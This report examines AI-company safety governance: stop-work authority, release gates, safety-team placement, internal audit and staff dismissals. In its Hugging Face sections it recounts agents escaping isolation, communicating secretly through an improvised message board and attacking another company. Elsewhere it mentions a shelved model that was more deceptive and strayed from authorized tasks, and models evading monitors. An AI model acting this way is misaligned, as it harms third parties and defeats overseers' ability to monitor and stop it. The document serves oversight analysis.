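### Independence and distance

A safety office separated from the people it checks may understand their work less well. The Campbell Institute says that central offices can produce rules that do not suit a particular site, while safety staff in the operating units better understand the jobs and their hazards. But those staff often have two bosses. An earlier survey cited by the institute found that safety professionals in decentralized structures were less certain of their responsibilities and authority.

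In the 1990s, NASA lost some of its ability to observe shuttle work directly, without making its safety staff more independent. It handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half, and relied more on reviews and statistics. Experienced engineers left, and the agency increasingly depended on the contractor to find problems. A safety office that depended on a contractor in this way could have its own budget and report directly to the administrator, and still know only what the contractor told it.

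The trade-off depends on how many hazards safety staff see, how many they raise and how many their superiors have corrected. In a hypothetical university with 100 serious hazards a year, specialists who work in the laboratories see 60 and visiting inspectors see 20. Staff who report to a department chair raise half of what they see, and the chair has half of those corrected. If staff have a line to the provost, both shares rise to 90 percent.

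| Arrangement | Seen | Raised | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the laboratories, reports to the chair | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Visits occasionally, reports to the provost | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Works in the laboratories, reports to the provost | 60 | 54 | 49 |

The first two arrangements do about equally well, for opposite reasons. The third combines their strengths and triples the number of corrections. Familiarity might make its specialists more reluctant to complain, but they would have to keep quiet about 70 percent of the hazards they saw for the visiting inspectors to match their results.

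Eastern's radiation staff came close to this combination, since they worked in the laboratories every week or two but belonged to a separate group of specialists. The Navy's nuclear programme achieves it differently, by regularly moving key headquarters staff into field posts. Both approaches cost money. The Aerospace Corporation employed about 2,200 technical staff and had its own laboratories, so it could check a rocket without relying on the builder's word. Few universities could afford anything similar for every laboratory, but they could keep a few specialists in the most dangerous ones and have someone outside the department decide their pay.

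## Who can halt a training run or a release at an AI company

Safety staff at an AI company need the right to stop dangerous experiments, as they do in a chemistry laboratory. They also need a way to find out what is running, because the experiments run on computers in a data centre and staff can follow them only through software that records what the model does.

### Four points at which work can stop

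Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and other data. They then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Before the company releases the model to customers, employees often use it in their work, and testers measure its abilities, sometimes by giving it live tools such as a working command line.

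A company can halt work on a model during training, internal use or a test with live tools, or just before release. A release gate is a decision point that a model must pass before the company deploys it, internally or publicly. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers from METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, describes more frequent checks. A company that followed it would run a quick assessment at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model. It would run others before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or relying on it for significant internal work.

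The argument for halting work before release is that a model can do harm while the company is still building it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) adds that a company can also endanger people without deploying anything, for instance if criminals steal its research. A review held only at release would not prevent either kind of harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

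In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software. The agents got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking abilities fully, and nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

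Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. The table is based on the group's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents exchange messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team notices but does not grasp the significance. |
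| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which also wipes the message board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. At about this time the agents find another way to communicate. |
| A weekend in July | Agents take more than 17,000 actions in the attack on Hugging Face. |
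| About a week later | OpenAI realizes that its models were responsible, after Hugging Face has disclosed the attack. |

OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. Nobody at the company knew the attack was happening that weekend, so nobody could have used stop-work authority to halt it.

Staff saw the message board in May and suspicious activity in June but misjudged both, much as the Deepwater Horizon crew misread their pressure test. The lack of monitoring therefore does not explain these earlier mistakes. Staff also had the power to stop the tests, since they had paused them before resuming on 7 July. But the pause only delayed the danger, because the agents got out again after the server was repaired.

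These signs look clearer in hindsight than they probably did in June. One OpenAI employee acknowledged that related incidents had "been happening for a while", which may have made each new one seem routine, as foam strikes did at NASA. Monitoring would have given staff more information, but someone would still have had to recognize that it was serious.

### How OpenAI now stops training and tests

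Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company later paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. Staff checked each research workload before it resumed. Not For Private Gain reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's announcement does not name anyone who ordered the pause or who could approve a restart.

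The company also extended its monitoring. Classifiers, programs trained to detect particular patterns, now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of text generation. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

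The paging rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so the person on call doesn't have to prove that a danger is real. An independent technical authority was meant to do the same at NASA.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for training as well. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, these would amount to a "safety case", a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

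1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
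5. If a new problem undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company activates a plan for pausing every affected run.

The guidelines would also make research leaders' performance reviews depend partly on the safety case and on how they respond to incidents. This resembles the National Research Council's advice to consider safety in professors' promotions. OpenAI described the guidelines as early recommendations that it was still putting into practice.

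In November OpenAI added technical measures, which it outlined in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models train without internet access, and training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The same month, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

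The next table lists these rules alongside OpenAI's rules for release. "Astra" is the company's most advanced line of models in the second half of 2026.

| Work | Who may stop it | Trigger | Who may overrule the stop | Who approves a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Any one of the senior reviewers | An inadequate safety case | Not specified | Presumably the senior reviewers |
| Training or test with live tools | The safety, security and research teams on call | A likely security breach that they cannot rule out in 30 minutes | Not specified | Not specified |
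| Internal use of Astra with tools | The safety, security and research teams on call | A likely security breach that they cannot rule out in 30 minutes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Public release | OpenAI's leadership, or the board's Safety and Security Committee | Risks that safeguards do not sufficiently reduce | No one named for a stop by the committee | Leadership, subject to the committee |

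OpenAI has become fairly specific about who can halt work and when, but much less specific about how a halt ends. Research leaders could therefore have a say in overruling the safety team. At Michigan, by contrast, the head of environment, health and safety settles such disputes.

Before OpenAI restored internal use of a model that had misbehaved, it tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had done so. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This test is better evidence that a restart is safe than a repaired server is, although a model can also misbehave in situations that nobody has recorded.

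### An illustration: how much can happen before a stop?

Suppose agents attack another company at the average pace of the Hugging Face incident, about 354 actions an hour (17,000 over 48 hours). The table shows how many actions they would complete during each delay.

| Cause of the delay | Time | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an order to stop | 35 seconds | 3 |
| Raising an alert | 30 minutes | 177 |
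| Raising an alert, then checking for a false alarm | 60 minutes | 354 |
| No one notices | 48 hours | 17,000 |

A monitor that detects the attack would help far more than a faster off switch. Even an hour's delay might be too long, because agents can steal a password in one action and probably work in bursts. OpenAI's 30-minute target for raising an alert starts only once its monitoring detects something.

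Monitors may also be least reliable on the riskiest models, which would weaken any stop that depends on monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, places a model in a higher risk tier if it can reliably evade detection.

### OpenAI's release gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks since April 2025, bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

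OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews a model's safeguards and can recommend a release, further tests or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The head of safety may therefore have more power over training than over release, because the September guidelines let that person veto a training run.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its non-profit's board, can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's leadership approves it. The non-profit controls OpenAI's business, which finished reorganizing in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to permit the change, made the committee's powers a condition. They also required the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission,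 not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions.

When it made the committee independent in 2024, OpenAI named four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

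The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter sits only on the non-profit's board, but almost all of its other directors also sit on the corporation's board. The people who would have to stop a release are therefore mostly directors of the company planning it. Not For Private Gain notes that the restructuring agreements require a second director who serves only the non-profit, and that OpenAI had not appointed one by September 2026.

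Kolter told Fortune that the committee could request delays, but would not say whether it had. He later testified, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. He said requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. The committee has therefore used its power, unlike the university that Basbug and colleagues describe, which threatened to close laboratories for safety violations but never did.

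Kolter's testimony does not reveal what would happen if the company resisted. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told them about the agents' earlier escapes. The committee mainly hears about a model when its launch approaches, so it is poorly placed to stop an earlier test that goes wrong.

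### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

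No public account appears to identify who made the decision. Jain explained it but did not necessarily make it. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, leadership may have acted alone, or the Safety and Security Committee may have intervened. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, adds that OpenAI had just announced a pause in training its newest model but does not name a decision-maker either.

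The case shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release because of how a model behaves, not only because of what a criminal could do with it. That makes later warnings from its safety staff more credible. But the case does not show that safety staff can stop a release the leadership wants, because OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident and another scandal could have hurt it more than a delay. An outsider judging the release gate would also need to know how many models were released despite poor results.

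### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, specialists assess the dangers of the company's models in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead.

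The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, which appears to give the officer a veto over the chief executive. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and no separate rule for restarting work, so presumably they would settle both questions themselves.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, usually learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring their approval here is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument tempting. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

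GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace, which may make the world less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. In its April change log, Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

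The change weakens the officer's position inside the company, even if the argument about competitors is right. An officer with a fixed trigger only has to show that a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not ready. Without a fixed trigger, the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, which include keeping up with rivals.

The reporting schedule also limits what outsiders can learn about internal use. If Anthropic determines that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it may have up to 30 days to publish an analysis. The officer can object before then, but the public can scrutinise the risks only after employees have started using the model.

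### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind assigns these decisions to groups. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, its response to a dangerous capability needed approval from corporate bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. That wording leaves open which council decides in a given case, and whether one council can block a release that another supports.

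This ambiguity remained in the summer of 2026. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It recommended that the company settle who has this authority and appoint an executive risk officer.

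The index also found that the safety frameworks of five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. The problem differs by company. Anthropic names its two decision-makers but doesn't say what happens if they disagree. At OpenAI, leadership can clearly overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the institute wants the company to remove that power. The finding predates the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's new rules for training, so it is out of date on who can stop a run at OpenAI.

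The Future of Life Institute found that all three companies had weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause on their own. The companies have since said they would support a pause that many developers joined, but have not said what would trigger it, who would judge or what would end it. Their internal rules leave much the same questions open.

### Can ordinary staff stop the work?

None of the three companies appears to have published a policy that lets any employee halt work, as Berkeley Lab and SLAC let everyone on site do. OpenAI's paging rule comes closest, but it covers only the teams on call, and only after an automated alert.

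An engineer at OpenAI might notice agents in a colleague's test exchanging messages when they should be isolated. The engineer can presumably cancel their own runs, and can report the colleague's test, since OpenAI lists employee escalation among the ways it detects safety incidents. But unless the monitoring pages a team, no published rule requires anyone to pause the test during the investigation. Somebody could decide that stopping is unnecessary, as the responders did on 27 June.

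An Anthropic engineer in the same position can report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, to tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and to protect the person from retaliation. It also promises not to use agreements that forbid criticism of the company (non-disparagement agreements) to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to ask informally about a possible breach, which should help employees who are unsure whether a rule applies.

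These promises protect people who report a problem, but reporting does not stop a run. They also depend on the company to enforce them against itself. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act adds some outside protection. It forbids AI developers to punish employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, but it does not give those employees a right to halt anything. A written policy may also offer little protection in practice. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

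Misusing a general right to stop work would cost more at an AI company than in most laboratories, because one mistaken halt could idle a very large and expensive computer system. A company could limit that cost by letting any employee pause a single test, or cut off a model's tools, until the on-call team has looked into the problem. Under this rule, whoever noticed the message board in May could have paused the agents before understanding what they were doing.

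## Where AI companies place their safety staff

An employee with the right to halt a training run can use it only if they know the run is happening and are willing to displease the people who set their pay. Both conditions depend on where the company places its safety staff. AI companies have tried several arrangements and changed them often.

### Four placements

A central safety team is a separate group that tests models, studies how to make them behave well and advises the rest of the company. Other safety researchers work inside the teams that train models or build products, and answer to those teams' managers. Eastern's radiation staff also worked inside laboratories, but they answered to the safety office. A board-level safety function answers to the directors, who can overrule the chief executive. Internal auditors also report to the board, but they check whether the company's controls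 work and whether people follow them, not whether a model is safe.

The table compares the advantages and drawbacks of each placement. "Staying power" means the ability to survive a change of leader, a budget cut or a reorganization. The entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Placement | Sight of the work | Independence | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central safety team | Good, if other teams share their plans and systems | Depends on which executive the team reports to | Weak, since an executive can split the team up |
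| Safety researchers inside training or product teams | Best, because they are there every day | Weakest, because their manager has a launch to deliver | The people may stay while other tasks crowd out their safety work |
| Board-level function | Poor, because directors rely on what others bring them | Strong, if the directors are not also running the business | Strong, if a law or legal agreement requires it |
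| Internal audit | Broad, but only at intervals | Strong, if the board controls the chief auditor's job | Probably strong, though few companies have tried it for AI safety |

Suppose a group tests a model's hacking abilities without running the monitors that should watch the model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. A safety researcher in the group might notice on the first day, but would have to complain to a manager who is waiting for the results. The central safety team could object more freely, if somebody had told it about the test. Auditors could compare a list of all tests with a list of monitored ones and find every gap, but perhaps only months later. The board would hear about the problem when one of the others reported it.

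### OpenAI's changing safety teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, as Lawfare reported.

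Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. An AI safety team without enough computing power is much like a university safety office running out of money, because researchers cannot test a safeguard without running models.

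Superalignment's leader had about as much scientific standing as anyone in the company, so low rank does not explain what happened to the team. A team that owes its position to one eminent person may not survive that person's departure.

OpenAI has since made several more changes. The table draws on Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Gizmodo, Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

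| Date | Change | What happened to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike had resigned |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI | Miles Brundage resigned |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then resigned in July |
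| July 2026 | The safety teams move under a new vice president of research and safety | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly splits up Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks; OpenAI denies it | Dylan Scandinaro moved to studying AI that improves itself |

Other safety leaders also left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025.

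These changes do not prove that OpenAI singled out safety. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". Twelve executives left in the first eight months or so of 2026, by Business Insider's count, and OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. But frequent reorganization can harm safety work even if it affects everybody, because safety staff have less time to get to know the work they oversee. Scandinaro ran Preparedness for about five months, while one of Eastern's radiation specialists had 40 years to get to know the laboratories.

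### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025. The job was to lead the strategy and execution of its Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi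 Jain, its head of safety.

In both accounts, different senior people look after different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. One of the main worries about a split is that nobody would see all the risks together. In OpenAI's version, Jain would. But Jain also runs the rest of the company's safety work, whereas Scandinaro's whole job was assessing severe risks. OpenAI's reply did not name a new head of Preparedness.

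There is a reasonable case for splitting such a team. Warnings can pile up in a central group without anyone acting on them, and its members may know the models less well than the people who build them. The Next Web notes that many security organizations have moved specialists closer to engineers for this reason. Specialists who work beside the engineers but answer to the head of safety are in a position similar to that of Eastern's radiation staff, for whom the arrangement worked well. If they answer to the managers of the teams they assess, they are more like Eastern's coordinators, whom department chairs mostly ignored. OpenAI's statement supports the first reading, but a formal reporting line to Jain does not show who sets deadlines or decides bonuses.

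The order of events is awkward for both OpenAI and its critics. The reported split came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In early August, with the team supposedly gone, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. Someone at the company could therefore still make that decision, though it may have been easier while lawmakers and reporters were watching.

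### Between the head of safety and the board

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Jain, initially the interim head of safety systems, works under Glaese. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

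This arrangement has the same advantage and conflict as putting a university's safety office under the vice president for research. Glaese can tell research teams to fix a problem, but one executive may end up settling a dispute between a safety team and a training team by weighing one of their own duties against another. An employee who disagrees with the decision needs a way to appeal to someone other than that executive.

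In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano had evaluated advanced models for the US government and had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business, so he seems to be the second director required by the restructuring agreements to serve on the non-profit's board but not the business's.

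An expert member can ask better questions and is harder to mislead. But he still relies mainly on staff for information about the company, and the committee is more useful to worried researchers if they can contact it without asking Glaese first.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Less is public about the internal arrangements of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic has put formal responsibility near the top of its research organization. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He replaced Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who had been chief technology officer.

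Researchers at Anthropic could not dismiss such an officer as a bureaucrat who does not understand the work, whereas safety staff at Eastern lacked standing. The weakness at Anthropic is that a chief science officer is judged partly by how good the models are, and so wants the work they check to succeed. A university would face the same conflict if it made its most successful chemist the head of EHS.

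Anthropic has sometimes brought in outsiders to check its assessments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's review of Anthropic's analysis of whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR relied mostly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but makes the review depend on the quality of the company's answers.

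In August 2024, Google DeepMind researchers described the company's central organization for AI safety and alignment, led by Anca Dragan. One part studied how to keep very capable AI under control in the long term and tested models for dangerous abilities, while another did the safety training of the company's Gemini models. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, chaired the company's AGI Safety Council in 2025.

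All three companies have put senior scientists in charge of safety, but the staff below them may have less protection. It is not publicly clear who at any of the three decides how much computing power a safety team gets, or who sets the pay of a researcher who has held up a launch.

### What European and Californian rules require

European and Californian rules require companies to say who is responsible for managing severe risks, but let them decide where in the company those people work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

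The code's eighth commitment requires a company to define and document who is responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring severe risks. Someone must also give the board, or an equivalent body, assurance that these processes are adequate, meaning a statement, backed by evidence, that the controls work. Gomez and colleagues stress that companies may choose who provides this assurance and how.

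OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing severe risks for EU purposes, and another subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with Californian law. Such formal responsibilities can be far removed from daily work, and neither determines whether a safety researcher in San Francisco can get a manager to change a test.

The framework must be reviewed at least every 12 months. OpenAI's legal department decides which factors matter for that review, and company lawyers and compliance staff check whether people follow the rules. These checks are useful, but lawyers who report to executives are not as independent as auditors who report to the board would be.

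California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the internal governance practices used to implement it. They must also let staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, update those staff each month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

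This partly provides the protected line to senior leaders that NASA's engineers lacked during Columbia's last flight. But quarterly reporting may be too slow for an AI company. OpenAI's agents first used their improvised message board in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July, so a report made in May might not have reached the directors until after the attack. A researcher who reports anonymously from a team of five may also soon be identified.

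### The proposal for internal audit

Internal audit has existed since the 1930s and is standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. OpenAI will probably need internal auditors for its accounts if it sells shares to the public. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies also use auditors to check their safety controls.

A chief audit executive would list the most important risks and propose an annual plan for the board to approve. The auditors could work at three levels and would need wide access to documents, systems and staff.

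| Level | Example of what auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a filter still blocks dangerous answers when someone tries to get round it | Fast | High |
| System | Whether monitors cover risky tests and staff respond to the alerts | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether anyone released a model without the required approval | Slowest | Low |

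Checks on governance are the cheapest because they consist mostly of interviews and reading documents, but they can miss serious problems. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had written risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, and an auditor who read only the procedures could have been satisfied. But Equifax had failed to patch known weaknesses, and criminals used them to break in.

The system level is most relevant to the Hugging Face incident, because auditors routinely find controls that do not cover everything they should. They can do this without special insight into how a model works and without having to persuade the scientist in charge of the test.

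A company can also choose between employing its own auditors and hiring an outside firm. In-house auditors know the company's systems and can safely see its secrets, but outsiders may think the company can't assess itself impartially. An engineer who moves into audit should wait before examining controls they designed. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to very sensitive material and may also hope to sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, with a chief auditor inside the company who brings in specialists. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a mixed one, and then to a largely internal one by 2024.

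Keeping audits in step with new models is a harder problem. Companies usually audit their riskiest activities once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would appear between annual audits. Quick reviews that take six to eight weeks are more practical, though even these take about half the time between models. More frequent audits also take up more of the safety staff's time, because they have to answer the auditors' questions.

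Nobody has yet shown that internal audit would make AI companies safer. The proposal is based on other industries, where internal audit is normal but scandals still happen. An auditor can report a finding to directors who have the power to act on it, in a form that executives cannot easily edit, but cannot halt a training run.

### Accounts from responsible-AI and safety staff

Technology companies employed people to deal with bias, privacy and other ethical problems in AI products before today's frontier safety teams became prominent. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found that company policies, everyday practice and results were loosely connected, much as with the safety rules at Eastern.

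These workers described three obstacles. Their companies prioritized launches, and a worker who raised a problem late could delay one. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganizations cut people off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. As a result, workers took a personal risk whenever they raised a concern, and those from marginalized groups felt this risk most.

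The study predates the current generation of models, and its interviewees worked on different problems. Safety staff at frontier companies may find it easier to produce numbers, because tests of hacking or biological knowledge yield scores. The other two obstacles still seem to be present. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times found that repeated reshuffles had frustrated OpenAI's staff.

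David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI moved from launch to launch too fast to be careful, and that AI companies need the rigour of nuclear plants (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and told NPR that the culture was "broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

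Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AI's risks. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was suitable to publish.

People who resign in protest are not representative of staff, since contented colleagues have less reason to write essays and unhappy ones who stay may keep quiet. Their accounts are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. But Robinson's complaint about launches matches what people at other companies told Ali and colleagues years earlier, so it is harder to attribute to his disappointment alone.

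### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

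Korbak said the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breaches, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Companies need to protect secrets, especially the details of security flaws. But safety researchers who work with outside investigators have to share information to do their jobs, and their employer decides afterwards whether they shared too much. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because colleagues know only what they are told.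 A rule setting out in advance what staff may share with outside investigators, with someone other than their managers deciding doubtful cases, would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

### Do AI researchers resemble PIs?

The case for borrowing these measures from university laboratories holds only if leading AI researchers resemble principal investigators in status, safety staff depend on others much as environmental health and safety (EHS) officers do, and the measures work for the same reasons in both places.

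The first premise is partly right. AI companies compete for good researchers, and at least seven left OpenAI for Meta in 2025. An executive who disciplines a top researcher therefore risks losing them to a competitor, just as a dean who disciplines a professor risks losing the professor's grants.

But a PI has tenure and holds the group's funding, while an AI researcher usually has neither. The company owns the computers, the data and the model, and can move a researcher to other work within days. Mark Chen changed who OpenAI's safety teams reported to with one memo, whereas Eastern spent hundreds of hours negotiating what should happen to a professor who did nothing.

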